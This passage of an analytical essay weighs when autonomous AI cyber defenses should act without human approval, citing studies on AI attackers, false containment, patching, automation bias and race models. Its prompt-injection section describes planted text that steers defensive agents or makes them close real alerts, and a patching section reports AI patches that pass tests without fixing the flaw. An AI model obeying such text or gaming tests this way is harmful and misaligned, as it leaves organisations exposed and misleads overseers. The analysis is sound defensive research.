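These are correlations, and a company that hardens its systems probably does other things well too. Marsh also looked at each control separately, and its data predate attackers' use of agents like ARTEX. But an ordinary IT team can apply the controls with the largest effects by following public guidelines, and there is no obvious reason why closing an unused service would stop working when the attacker is a machine.

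The evidence on backups gives weaker support for prevention. Companies with backups paid ransoms about as often as companies without them. Companies that could recover paid in 65% of incidents, against 84% for the rest, so many backups presumably failed when needed. Keeping a copy offline stops an intruder from deleting it, but staff still have to practice restoring it. If a working backup would avoid $300,000 of the fast intruder's $450,000 in damage, the threshold for isolation rises from 10% to 25%. If the intruder is stealing data instead of encrypting it, the backup doesn't reduce the damage and the threshold stays at 10%.

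Memory-safe code would remove flaws that let an attacker read or write memory that a program should not touch. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much this would help against AI. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave this OpenAI model 226 tasks on real software and hardware, and the model solved 86. Of the three previously unknown flaws that Irregular describes, two were memory flaws, one in a database and one in a browser. The third let a phone app alter text messages that it had permission only to read, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented that. The browser flaw would not have been enough against an ordinary user, because Irregular had switched off the sandbox that confines web pages. The model had no success against fully hardened targets.

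### Prepared networks against AI attackers

Tests on practice networks give the most direct evidence on segmentation. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several networks, first undefended and then with an AI defender that could change settings and respond without approval. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. On a company network, the defender only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%.

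A smaller, cheaper model defended the military network as well as the leading model did, because the network's existing hardening made up for the model's weaknesses. On the company network, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than the leading model, but it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The network lost 11 of its 13 machines, as many as with no defender, so the faster detection did not reduce the losses.

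*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more contests on two such networks. Attackers compromised the company network in all ten attempts and the military network in none, whichever of two models was defending. An unopposed attacker had reportedly needed about 4 hours for a company network and 48 for a military one split between two organizations. The extra 44 hours is enough for any SOC to review an alert. The two networks differ in many ways, though, so layout may not explain all of the difference in results. The contests included no human defenders, and the AI defenders had half an hour before each attack to change passwords and tighten firewalls. The results don't separate the effect of this preparation from that of their later reactions.

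But preparation has limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called Zero Energy with stronger security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. A company that relies on hardening alone should expect a model this capable to get through eventually.

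The fastest run in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) took 5 hours 18 minutes, with a head start from a setup error and no security team watching. If the network had raised a clear alert in the first hour, analysts would have had more than four hours to act on it. The test cannot show whether the network would have raised one, and those hours would not have helped a company with no one to read the alert.

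### Why some fast reaction is unavoidable

Advocates of autonomous defense can accept all of this and answer that most organizations are not prepared and will not be soon. A hospital may depend on a scanner that works only with an operating system that lost support years ago. In one of the studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, companies running such end-of-life software were 3.69 times as likely to make an insurance claim, but the hospital cannot replace the scanner this month. Segmenting an old network can also break connections that nobody has documented. Cisco, which sells network equipment, recommends boundaries to slow attacks while companies update their systems, which may take years.

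Stolen credentials are a second difficulty, because segmentation rules give an intruder with an administrator's password the same access as the administrator. TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report* describes attackers who blend into legitimate access in this way and rely less on malware. Credential Guard hides secrets stored on a machine, but Redmondmag (2026) notes that it changes where defenders need to look without eliminating the risk. ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, proposes tying network access to the user and device and asking for further proof of identity when someone tries to reach another machine. That would stop many stolen passwords from working, but it would also interrupt legitimate users more often.

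Attackers also find flaws that nobody has planned for, as on Zero Energy. Segmentation and least privilege still limit what an intruder can reach through such flaws, but they cannot help much if the flaw is in the firewall or the login system itself.

Staff shortages matter most at companies with nobody on duty at night. Suppose the slow intruder, who does $50,000 of damage during a half-hour review, breaks in eight hours before the only analyst arrives. At the same rate, *L* is $800,000, and the threshold for isolating a server falls from 50% to about 6%. A detector far too inaccurate to act alone during the day could be accurate enough to do so overnight. The company could also pay an outside service to watch its alerts, but the service would need permission to act on them.

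Microsoft adds that responders cannot simply turn off the servers that check everyone's passwords, and that restoring trust in them after a theft takes time. It is therefore much better to stop the theft from spreading while it is happening. Together, these points are a good reason to let some containment run unattended, but they don't show that an AI agent has to choose the response or needs authority over much more than the machine or account under attack.

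### Between approval and a free hand

One alternative is a fixed rule that a person approves in advance. Coalition, a cyber insurer that also sells security services, advertises a system that applies fixed rules before any language model, isolates computers and resets passwords automatically, and leaves exceptions to people. Coalition says this is because language models can be slow and give varying answers, which is sound reasoning even though it comes from a sales page. The system still acts without approval each time, so fixed rules don't refute the broadest form of the claim that speed has to be met with autonomy. But staff can read a rule, test it and know what it will do. An AI agent is more useful when an attack doesn't fit any rule, though its response is also hardest to predict in those cases.

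A second possibility is a short hold, in which the machine cuts something off and a person promptly decides whether to restore it. Goet, a security blogger, credits someone named Raviv with calling this "fire first, ask questions later". Microsoft limits Defender's automatic isolation to the affected workstation and lets customers keep chosen services running while it is isolated. CyberExperts (2026) points out that isolation can contain a malicious program already running on a laptop, which disabling an account cannot do because the program doesn't need the account.

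Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 if an analyst lifts the hold within half an hour, instead of $50,000 for a longer isolation. Against the fast intruder, the share of alerts that must be real to justify a hold falls from 10% to about 1%, so the detector whose alerts were real only 5% of the time would be accurate enough. But with 100,000 raw alerts a day, that detector would impose about 210 holds, or one every seven minutes. Holds give analysts more time for each alert, but the company still needs enough analysts to review them. If nobody does, the company either leaves healthy machines offline or lets the intruder back in when the hold expires.

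AI can also investigate without acting. In *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"* (Palmer, 2026), Joe Slowik of the alerting company Dataminr says that human-only defense cannot keep up. He gives the example of React2Shell, where a SOC without AI might have needed days to compile a report on how to respond. Yet he expects people to keep making the decisions, with AI gathering the facts. If this shortens the review of an alert from 30 minutes to 5, and damage accumulates steadily, the fast intruder's *L* falls from $450,000 to $75,000 and the threshold for acting without approval rises from 10% to 40%. Slowik's warning therefore supports using AI, but it is a poor argument for removing human approval.

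### Which actions cannot wait

An action cannot wait for approval if serious damage will occur before a person can respond and no earlier preparation or milder measure would prevent it. Stopping a program that is encrypting files and disconnecting a workstation that is sending out stolen data both meet this test. So does blocking a web request that matches a known attack, because the request takes effect as soon as it arrives. A fixed rule or a short hold is often enough in these cases.

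It is less clear whether people can act fast enough to stop an intruder from spreading. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, and people in Canale's simulation took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain attacks. An average intruder would therefore reach a second machine at about the time the analyst acted, or before then if the alert came late. On a flat network with shared passwords, a company has good reason to let software hold a suspicious session without waiting for a person. If segmentation and separate passwords delay the intruder by several hours, a person has time to decide.

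Marketing tends to blur this difference. The consulting firm EY says an AI attack now takes 27 seconds to breach an organization's defenses, and concludes that companies need AI to fight AI. The number matches CrowdStrike's fastest breakout time, which measures how long an attacker takes to spread after getting in. The average is about 64 times as long. A company that based its policy on the fastest case would automate many decisions that it usually has half an hour to make.

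Once a working exploit is circulating, a public server usually has to be patched quickly, but an engineer can approve the patch in an hour. In the meantime, a firewall rule can block known ways of using the flaw. *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* (Goldfarb, 2026) treats this "virtual patching" as part of defense in depth, the practice of putting several barriers in an attacker's way. Adkins and colleagues imagine a later stage in which AI writes and installs patches for other companies' products, which would raise questions about correctness and liability that patching faster would not resolve.

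Once a machine is isolated, deleting the malicious files and rebuilding the machine can wait. Closing an alert as harmless doesn't stop an attack, so attackers' speed is no reason to automate it, though the shortage of analysts may be. Revoking every password in a company is sometimes urgent, but it is rare enough that a person can usually be on call to do it, while an automated system suspends the few accounts that are misbehaving.

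## How autonomous and hurried defenses fail

Some defensive actions cannot wait for a person, but a machine that acts in time can still do the wrong thing. The third premise is that today's systems do so too often when nobody checks them. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals in which 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, mainly false positives, trouble spotting new threats, and confident answers that turned out to be wrong. That share was well above the previous year's, but use had also spread from half of practitioners to 78%, so more of them had the chance to see a failure. Experiments are better evidence, because a survey of this kind cannot measure how often the tools are wrong or how much harm the mistakes do.

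### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

False containment means cutting off a legitimate user, program or machine. It can start with a harmless event. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, gives the example of a new program that appears on ten servers at once. An agent can check this against an installation request, but not if the administrators install the software first and tell people later. If one server's clock is wrong, the agent may also put events in the wrong order and build a convincing story from them.

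Ordinary work also changes, and new habits can look suspicious. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. An agent that isolated a server after every such alert would be responding to a genuine risk only 5.8% of the time, which is below even the 10% threshold for the fast intruder in the earlier example.

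*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four language models behave when they can contain an attack themselves. Each model faced 40 simulated incidents in which an attacker sent a phishing email, used a stolen password, spread to another machine and tried to steal data. The model had 15 steps to read logs and emails, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts.

| Model | Incidents in which it contained something | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containments as a share of incidents in which it acted |
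|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but usually cut off something harmless as well. They took between 46% and 62.5% of their containment actions before looking up any trusted evidence about the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in the fewest incidents, mainly because it contained nothing in more than a third of incidents. When it did act, it erred about as often as DeepSeek 3.2.

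Counting incidents with at least one mistake makes the models look worse than counting individual actions would. They made roughly 43 wrong containments for every 100 correct ones, so about 70% of their containments were correct. That would pass the 50% threshold for isolating a server against the slow intruder. But every incident in the simulation contained a real attack, whereas almost all alerts in a working SOC are harmless, so a model that acts this readily would be right much less often there. Barnes's instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes did not test human analysts for comparison.

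Newer models have since replaced all four. Canale's simulation did include harmless activity, and 12.5% of the automatic actions were wrong instead of about 30%, though other software had already filtered the alerts.

Canale found a bigger problem with the alerts that a language model dismissed. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed the alerts on 31% to 44% of the attacks. Antipov describes one way this can happen. If a network log never arrives, an agent may find no suspicious connections and report no sign of an attack, even though the data it needed was missing.

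Training a model to give correct verdicts doesn't necessarily help it catch attacks. Canale took a small model that wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. In six runs, the share of these alerts it wrongly closed rose to between 43% and 86%. The model may have learned that "harmless" is usually the right answer, which is true of alerts in general but doesn't help it find attacks.

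### Patches that pass their tests

A bad patch can appear to work until someone uses the software in an unusual way. The largest test so far of software repair without human help was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for flaws that the organizers had planted, and writing patches for them.

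Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, although DARPA and Ghanem both describe 68% as the share of found flaws. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, which would lower the shares found and patched to 77% and 61%. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

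These totals leave out the incorrect patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that 84% of the winning team's patches were correct and 79% of the runner-up's, but only 32% and 23% for the third- and fourth-place teams, whose systems submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish, in fifth place, had no incorrect patches. Its system tested each patched program with random inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, though the particular flaws it patched may also help explain the result. A team with half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score on a challenge, but a company that installed those patches without review could lose much more.

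Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler repair agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches prevented a crash without removing the flaw that caused it. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. A patch to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another patch introduced a memory leak. The model fees came to about $341, while checking the results took two person-weeks.

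The number of bad patches that get through depends heavily on the tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that combines several agents. The system produced 1 plausible but wrong patch out of 33 for planted flaws, and 10 out of 14 for flaws that nobody had planted. Only the planted flaws came with carefully designed tests of what the program should still be able to do. Newly discovered flaws in real software often won't have such tests unless somebody writes them first.

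*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists ways to pass a test without fixing the flaw, such as disabling the feature or making an exception for the test's exact input. If developers train new models on patches that passed, the models learn to write more patches of this kind. The paper calls a patch that stops the known attack but breaks part of a feature worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong, because when attackers are all copying one public exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit still gives the company time to fix the flaw, as a firewall rule would, provided the company keeps tracking the flaw as unfixed.

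Other studies found lower success rates than the best teams achieved. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 79 of 319 patches were fully correct. About half failed on both security and function, and 10.3% worked normally but left the flaw open, which is especially dangerous because nothing visibly breaks. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers flaws in programs that use language models, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Many blocked particular words in a model's output instead of controlling what the output could do.

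The studies used different flaws and models, and the better competition systems tested each patch against several attacks before submitting it. Newer models probably write better patches than any of these. But a company that installs patches without review still knows only whether they passed its tests. Producing a patch in 45 minutes is of limited use if the company needs another week to learn whether it works.

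### Text and alarms planted by an attacker

A defensive agent has to read what intruders write, because their emails, file names and commands are the evidence. An attacker can therefore plant text meant to steer the agent, a technique called prompt injection. In Barnes's simulation, obvious attempts to override the models' instructions succeeded at most 7% of the time, while text that fitted the situation succeeded 15% to 25% of the time. Barnes counted an attempt as successful if the model acted on a name or address that appeared only in the planted text.

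Even a modest success rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67%. People fall for forged messages too, but an analyst who spots one is likely to be suspicious of the next, whereas an agent may assess each alert without considering earlier ones.

Planted text can also lead an agent to do nothing. In Canale's experiments, innocent explanations in fields the attacker controlled made the model close more alerts about real attacks. Canale then allowed the model to close an alert only if its confidence was high and the alert's risk score was not high. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but attackers who adapted their explanations still got through.

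A staged alarm doesn't need any deceptive text. In Enriquez's test, genuine signs of an intrusion were enough to make Defender disable every account.

An attacker who takes over the agent itself can use its authority without having to fool it. If the agent can reset any password in a company, so can the intruder. The authority that makes an agent useful in an emergency also makes it worth taking over, and a company has to count a takeover among the risks of granting that authority, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

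### One model at many sites

Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same defensive agent, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of the agent wrongly isolating an important server. If the mistakes are independent, about one company loses a server each day. If all the copies make the same mistake together, all 1,000 companies lose a server on the same day about once every three years. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second, all the companies need the same technicians at once. Software doesn't need to be intelligent to fail this way, as a faulty CrowdStrike update showed in 2024.

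If an attacker plants text that misleads the agent at one company, the same text is likely to work at many others that run the same model. Copies of one model won't always fail together, though, because companies' networks and data differ. The vendor can also correct a mistake everywhere with one update.

A company can have the same problem internally if similar models write its code, defend it and test it. Ghanem describes this with a formula. Let *b* be the chance that the model writing the code introduces a certain kind of flaw in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the model checking it misses that flaw. The share of situations in which a flaw gets past both is:

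average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails half the time in the hardest fifth of situations and never otherwise, for an overall failure rate of 10%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together 1% of the time. Because the same situations are hard for both, they fail together 5% of the time, so the second model catches only half of the first's mistakes, rather than the 90% its own failure rate suggests.

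Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the errors were broadly the same whichever model wrote them. Ghanem also cites a study that found models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Buying the checker from a different vendor may therefore help less than expected, since both models have probably learned from much of the same public code. People share blind spots too. In an older experiment, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

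Most of this evidence is about writing or judging code, so it doesn't show how often defensive agents at different companies would isolate the same harmless machine. Ghanem also describes the idea that builder, defender and tester fail together as a hypothesis, which nobody has yet measured directly.

### Analysts who trust an all-clear

Companies often have a person make the final decision, but that person may simply follow the machine. Antipov's article begins with the claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks after an AI told them "safe" as analysts who worked without it. The figure closely matches the result of a Microsoft trial, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

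Bono randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that Microsoft's employees had reported as suspicious. The control group worked without AI. A second group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and learned that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. The third group received the emails in the order the agent set, without being told about the agent.

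The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono made some up. Each queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged safe, with a plausible explanation. Among analysts who saw this verdict, 46% missed the email, compared with 17% of the control group.

However, the analysts did not accept every verdict the agent gave. When it wrongly labeled an email malicious, 54% of those who saw the verdict agreed, but 48% of the control group made the same mistake, and the difference could easily be chance. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also correctly identified more of the harmless emails, 86% compared with 65%. They seem to have trusted the agent when it labeled an email harmless but checked for themselves when it labeled one malicious.

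*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found similar behavior in a working SOC, where an AI companion drafted verdicts for analysts. The analysts overruled it outright on seven tickets, all of which the AI had called malicious and the analysts closed as harmless. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the AI. A computer had contacted a well-known service that reports a user's internet address, as some malware does, and the AI mistook a reference to the malware for evidence from the computer. The analysts were evidently paying attention, but none of the seven was a ticket the AI had called harmless. That could mean either that the AI's harmless verdicts were right or that nobody caught the wrong ones.

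Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails that the agent judges harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already closes such emails automatically. This saves a lot of time, and on the original emails analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute. But automatic closing also removes the last chance to catch the agent's mistakes. If the agent labels 20 out of 100 malicious emails as safe, automatic closing misses all 20. Analysts who see the label would miss about 9 of them, and analysts who do not would miss 3 or 4. So even analysts swayed by the label would catch more than half of the agent's errors, and whether that is worth their time depends on how much harm a missed email does.

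The trial was short, and each analyst saw only one malicious email that the agent had wrongly marked safe. A busy analyst who had seen the agent get hundreds of verdicts right might check even less. In Ghanem's terms, someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. An organization can therefore have a human approve every action and still get much less protection than it would expect from its procedures.

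### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology failures disrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States. The White House found no sign of a coordinated attack, state involvement or any malign actor (*No Indication of a Cyberattack*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not think that rogue AI or foreign actors were responsible (Walsh, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are...*, 2026). Some officials attributed only some of the failures to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

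| Organization | What failed | Reported cause | Who blamed hurried patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services | Microsoft said that it did not stem from AI | No official named in the reports |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Communications, which grounded flights for hours | A network fault | No official named in the reports |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Banking services | Botched patches | Warner's office and, reportedly, bank chief executives |
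| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal system for sharing classified information | Botched patches | Warner's office and the director of national intelligence |
| Apple | Online services | None established | No official named in the reports |

The evidence is strongest for the NSA outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, attributed it to patching. For the banks, Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) relies on a spokesperson for Warner and on a newspaper report of what bank executives and the NSA told Congress. Warner himself suggested only that fixing AI-discovered flaws could be straining networks, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). Without technical reports from the banks, it is hard to know whether a faulty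 patch, a rushed installation or an older weakness was mainly responsible.

The explanation is plausible, because companies now have far more patching to do. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff don't always have time to fully test every update, because attackers can exploit the known flaws during testing. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, pointed out that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect.

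By these accounts, people approved and installed the patches, so the outages are evidence of haste, not of machine autonomy. They support the claim that AI pressures defenders to act before they are ready, but they also make human approval look less reliable as an alternative to autonomy. In the earlier patching example, installing a patch at once was worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during testing was above 1%, assuming testing would catch every bad patch. If rushed staff catch only a quarter of bad patches, the threshold drops to 0.25%. Poor human review therefore strengthens the case for automation, although an automated system would also need to know which other systems depend on the patched one.

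Shah calls the outages a failure of implementation. Steinhauer sees them as part of a necessary phase in which companies fix a backlog of flaws, leaving fewer to fix later. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The comparison fits a planned outage better than a patch that unexpectedly takes down a payment system while people are using it.

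Clayton also expects further disruptions as organizations update their AI models and computing systems (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). Former security officials similarly warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime if people are not careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). This would apply to patches from any source, but AI has greatly increased the number that need attention at once.

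### Harm and success in live use

Few public cases show an autonomous defender causing an outage at a working organization. Enriquez's test is one of the clearest demonstrations of how it could happen, but both that test and the contest in which a defending model locked itself out took place on purpose-built networks. Real outages of this kind may be rare, perhaps because most companies let automated defenses contain only single computers or accounts. They may also go unreported, since a company that wrongly isolates its own server for an hour has little reason to disclose the mistake, and its customers see only an ordinary outage.

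Vendors also choose which successes to publish. Defender isolated a computer at QNET without human approval, though it is unclear how much damage this prevented. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) measured the benefits more directly and found that analysts with an AI tool completed simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The study tested a single vendor's product, and people still made the decisions, so it supports AI assistance more than autonomy.

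Unattended systems have also found and repaired real flaws. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the systems in DARPA's competition found 25 previously unknown flaws in addition to the planted ones, and patched 12 of those 25. Even a system that writes imperfect patches can be valuable if someone checks its work, especially for software that would otherwise have no patch.

The results for containing attacks are promising only under certain conditions. Canale built a system in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let a language model, Gemini 4, decide on some of the rest. In three simulated companies, the system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it ruled on. In three new simulated companies, the system found 57%, and the model dismissed four. When Canale tested kinds of attack that had not been used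 to tune the system, the system found only 17%. A company that judged the system by attacks it already knew about would greatly overestimate how well the system handles new kinds.

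## Why organizations delegate before they are ready, and why it is hard to reverse

The fourth premise of the argument is that organizations deploy autonomous defenses even though these defenses make mistakes, and cannot easily reverse the decision. If attackers prefer slow targets, even a careful company can gain by delegating to machines that make expensive mistakes, because some of its attackers will move on to its competitors. The competitors then have the same reason to delegate, and all of the companies may end up worse off.

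### A game with two firms

A small game with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two similar firms face the same attackers, who do $8 million of damage a year in total and prefer whichever firm responds more slowly. Each firm either keeps human approval for containment or delegates it to a machine.

If both firms keep human approval, the attackers split their efforts and each firm loses $4 million. If only one delegates, most attackers target the other because it responds more slowly. The firm that delegates loses $1 million to attacks and $2 million to accidents, such as isolating healthy servers, while the other loses $7 million. If both delegate, the attackers split their efforts again, and each firm loses $4 million to attacks plus $2 million to accidents.

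| Yearly cost | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps approval | $4 million each | A $7 million, B $3 million |
| Firm A delegates | A $3 million, B $7 million | $6 million each |

Delegating saves a firm $1 million whatever the other firm does. Both therefore delegate, and each pays $6 million instead of the $4 million it would have paid if both had kept human approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has miscalculated or, by the earlier definition, delegated too early, because each would be worse off if it alone had kept human approval. Autonomy is premature only for the two firms taken together, and a firm cannot discover this by calculating its own action threshold.

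Now suppose attackers who fail against a fast firm give up instead of trying the other one. A firm then pays $3 million if it delegates and $4 million if it doesn't, whatever the other firm does. Both firms delegate and are better off, so there is no dilemma, although the machines cause as many accidents as before. The claim that companies push one another into delegating too early therefore depends on whether speed protects a firm even when other firms are just as fast, or only when they are slower.

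The truth is probably in between. Let *s* be the attack losses that a firm avoids by delegating, *a* the cost of its accidents, and *r* the share of the avoided losses that attackers inflict on the other firm instead. Delegating pays for a single firm if *s* is greater than *a*. It pays for both firms together only if:

(1 − *r*) × *s* > *a*

In the game, *s* is $3 million and *a* is $2 million, so both firms end up worse off by delegating if more than a third of the losses each one avoids move to the other.

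### How many attackers move on

Such a share has been measured for car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that the police can find the car after a theft. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studied its introduction in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain models in four states and dealers advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, so 18% of the prevented thefts had moved elsewhere. With that share in the two-firm game, each firm would pay about $3.5 million if both delegated, less than the $4 million they pay with human approval.

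Thieves in the United States could not tell which cars had Lojack, a hidden tracking device. Ayres and Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* found that auto theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, and that its social benefits in high-crime areas were about fifteen times its cost. Because the owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the benefit, too few people may buy protection that is hidden.

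Autonomous containment is mostly hidden too, since an intruder usually learns of it only when it acts, so it could also discourage attacks on slower companies. However, a car thief who picks the wrong car may go to prison, while a remote attacker stopped by containment often loses only some time and can try another company the same afternoon.

AI may make attackers less likely to leave a fast-responding firm for a slower one, because they no longer have to choose between them. A criminal who has time for only one intrusion a week will pick the slower firm, but one with many AI agents can attack both at once, so failing at one doesn't bring extra attacks on the other. Easier attacks therefore weaken firms' incentive to outpace each other, though they may give each firm a stronger reason of its own to respond quickly. Some attacks will still shift to slower firms if criminals' time is limited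 by work they do themselves, such as negotiating ransoms.

Companies can also protect one another by responding quickly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on 2003 work by Kunreuther and Heal, in which one company's weak protection raises its neighbors' risk, so companies spend too little on security. If an intruder at a software supplier can reach the supplier's customers through an update, those customers benefit when the supplier contains the intruder within a minute. The supplier might therefore delegate less than would be best for everyone.

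In formal models of attackers who choose their targets, companies can spend too much or too little on protection. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), an attacker strikes one of several defenders, and each defender protects itself whenever protection costs less than the loss it would suffer. If the loss is $10 million and protection costs $2 million each, 20 companies will all buy protection, spending $40 million to prevent a $10 million loss. Four companies would spend only $8 million, which would be worthwhile. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) finds that companies facing such an attacker spend too much when they depend little on one another, but may spend too little in other networks.

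Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, expects companies to spend too much on private defenses, which partly redirect attacks to others, and too little on sharing warning signs, which would help everyone detect a campaign. Bono infers this from the model's logic but doesn't derive it formally for many defenders. In the model, attackers also gain more from learning to evade a defense as companies deploy more of it, so a company's lead may not last. A company that delegated to get ahead could lose much of its advantage and still risk accidents.

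### Race models and the security dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a better-known race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

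If no team knows anybody's skill, each chooses the safety level

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *s* stands for safety, *n* is the number of teams, *μ* is the maximum skill, and *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, when maximum skill and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams mind each other's success only half as much, they take no risks. If two bitter rivals know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

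The AI race resembles the two-firm game in that everyone gives up safety for a relative advantage and ends up worse off. But *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the AI race ruins every team. An accident with an autonomous defense mainly harms the company that uses it and its customers, so companies have a stronger reason for caution than the teams do. Cyber defense also has no end point at which one company wins, so a company that delegates a year after its competitors has not permanently lost.

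Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which teams keep lowering their safety in response to one another. Their model does not make safety harder to restore than to give up, so it does not support the claim that defensive autonomy is hard to reverse.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race over time. Two firms develop an increasingly dangerous technology, and past a certain point each would like to stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past that point, but if they find out too slowly, they may continue until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on whether each firm believes the other is rational enough to stop.

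A similar delay matters in the two-firm game if the firms play it every month, with each cost in the table divided by twelve. If both firms have kept human approval and one secretly delegates, it saves money until the other notices and delegates too. Both then pay more than they did at the start. Over one year, secretly delegating saves money overall only if the other firm takes more than eight months to notice. Companies rarely publish how their containment settings work, so noticing could take that long, and an industry that wanted to keep human approval would need some way to verify that firms were doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that better information can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped.

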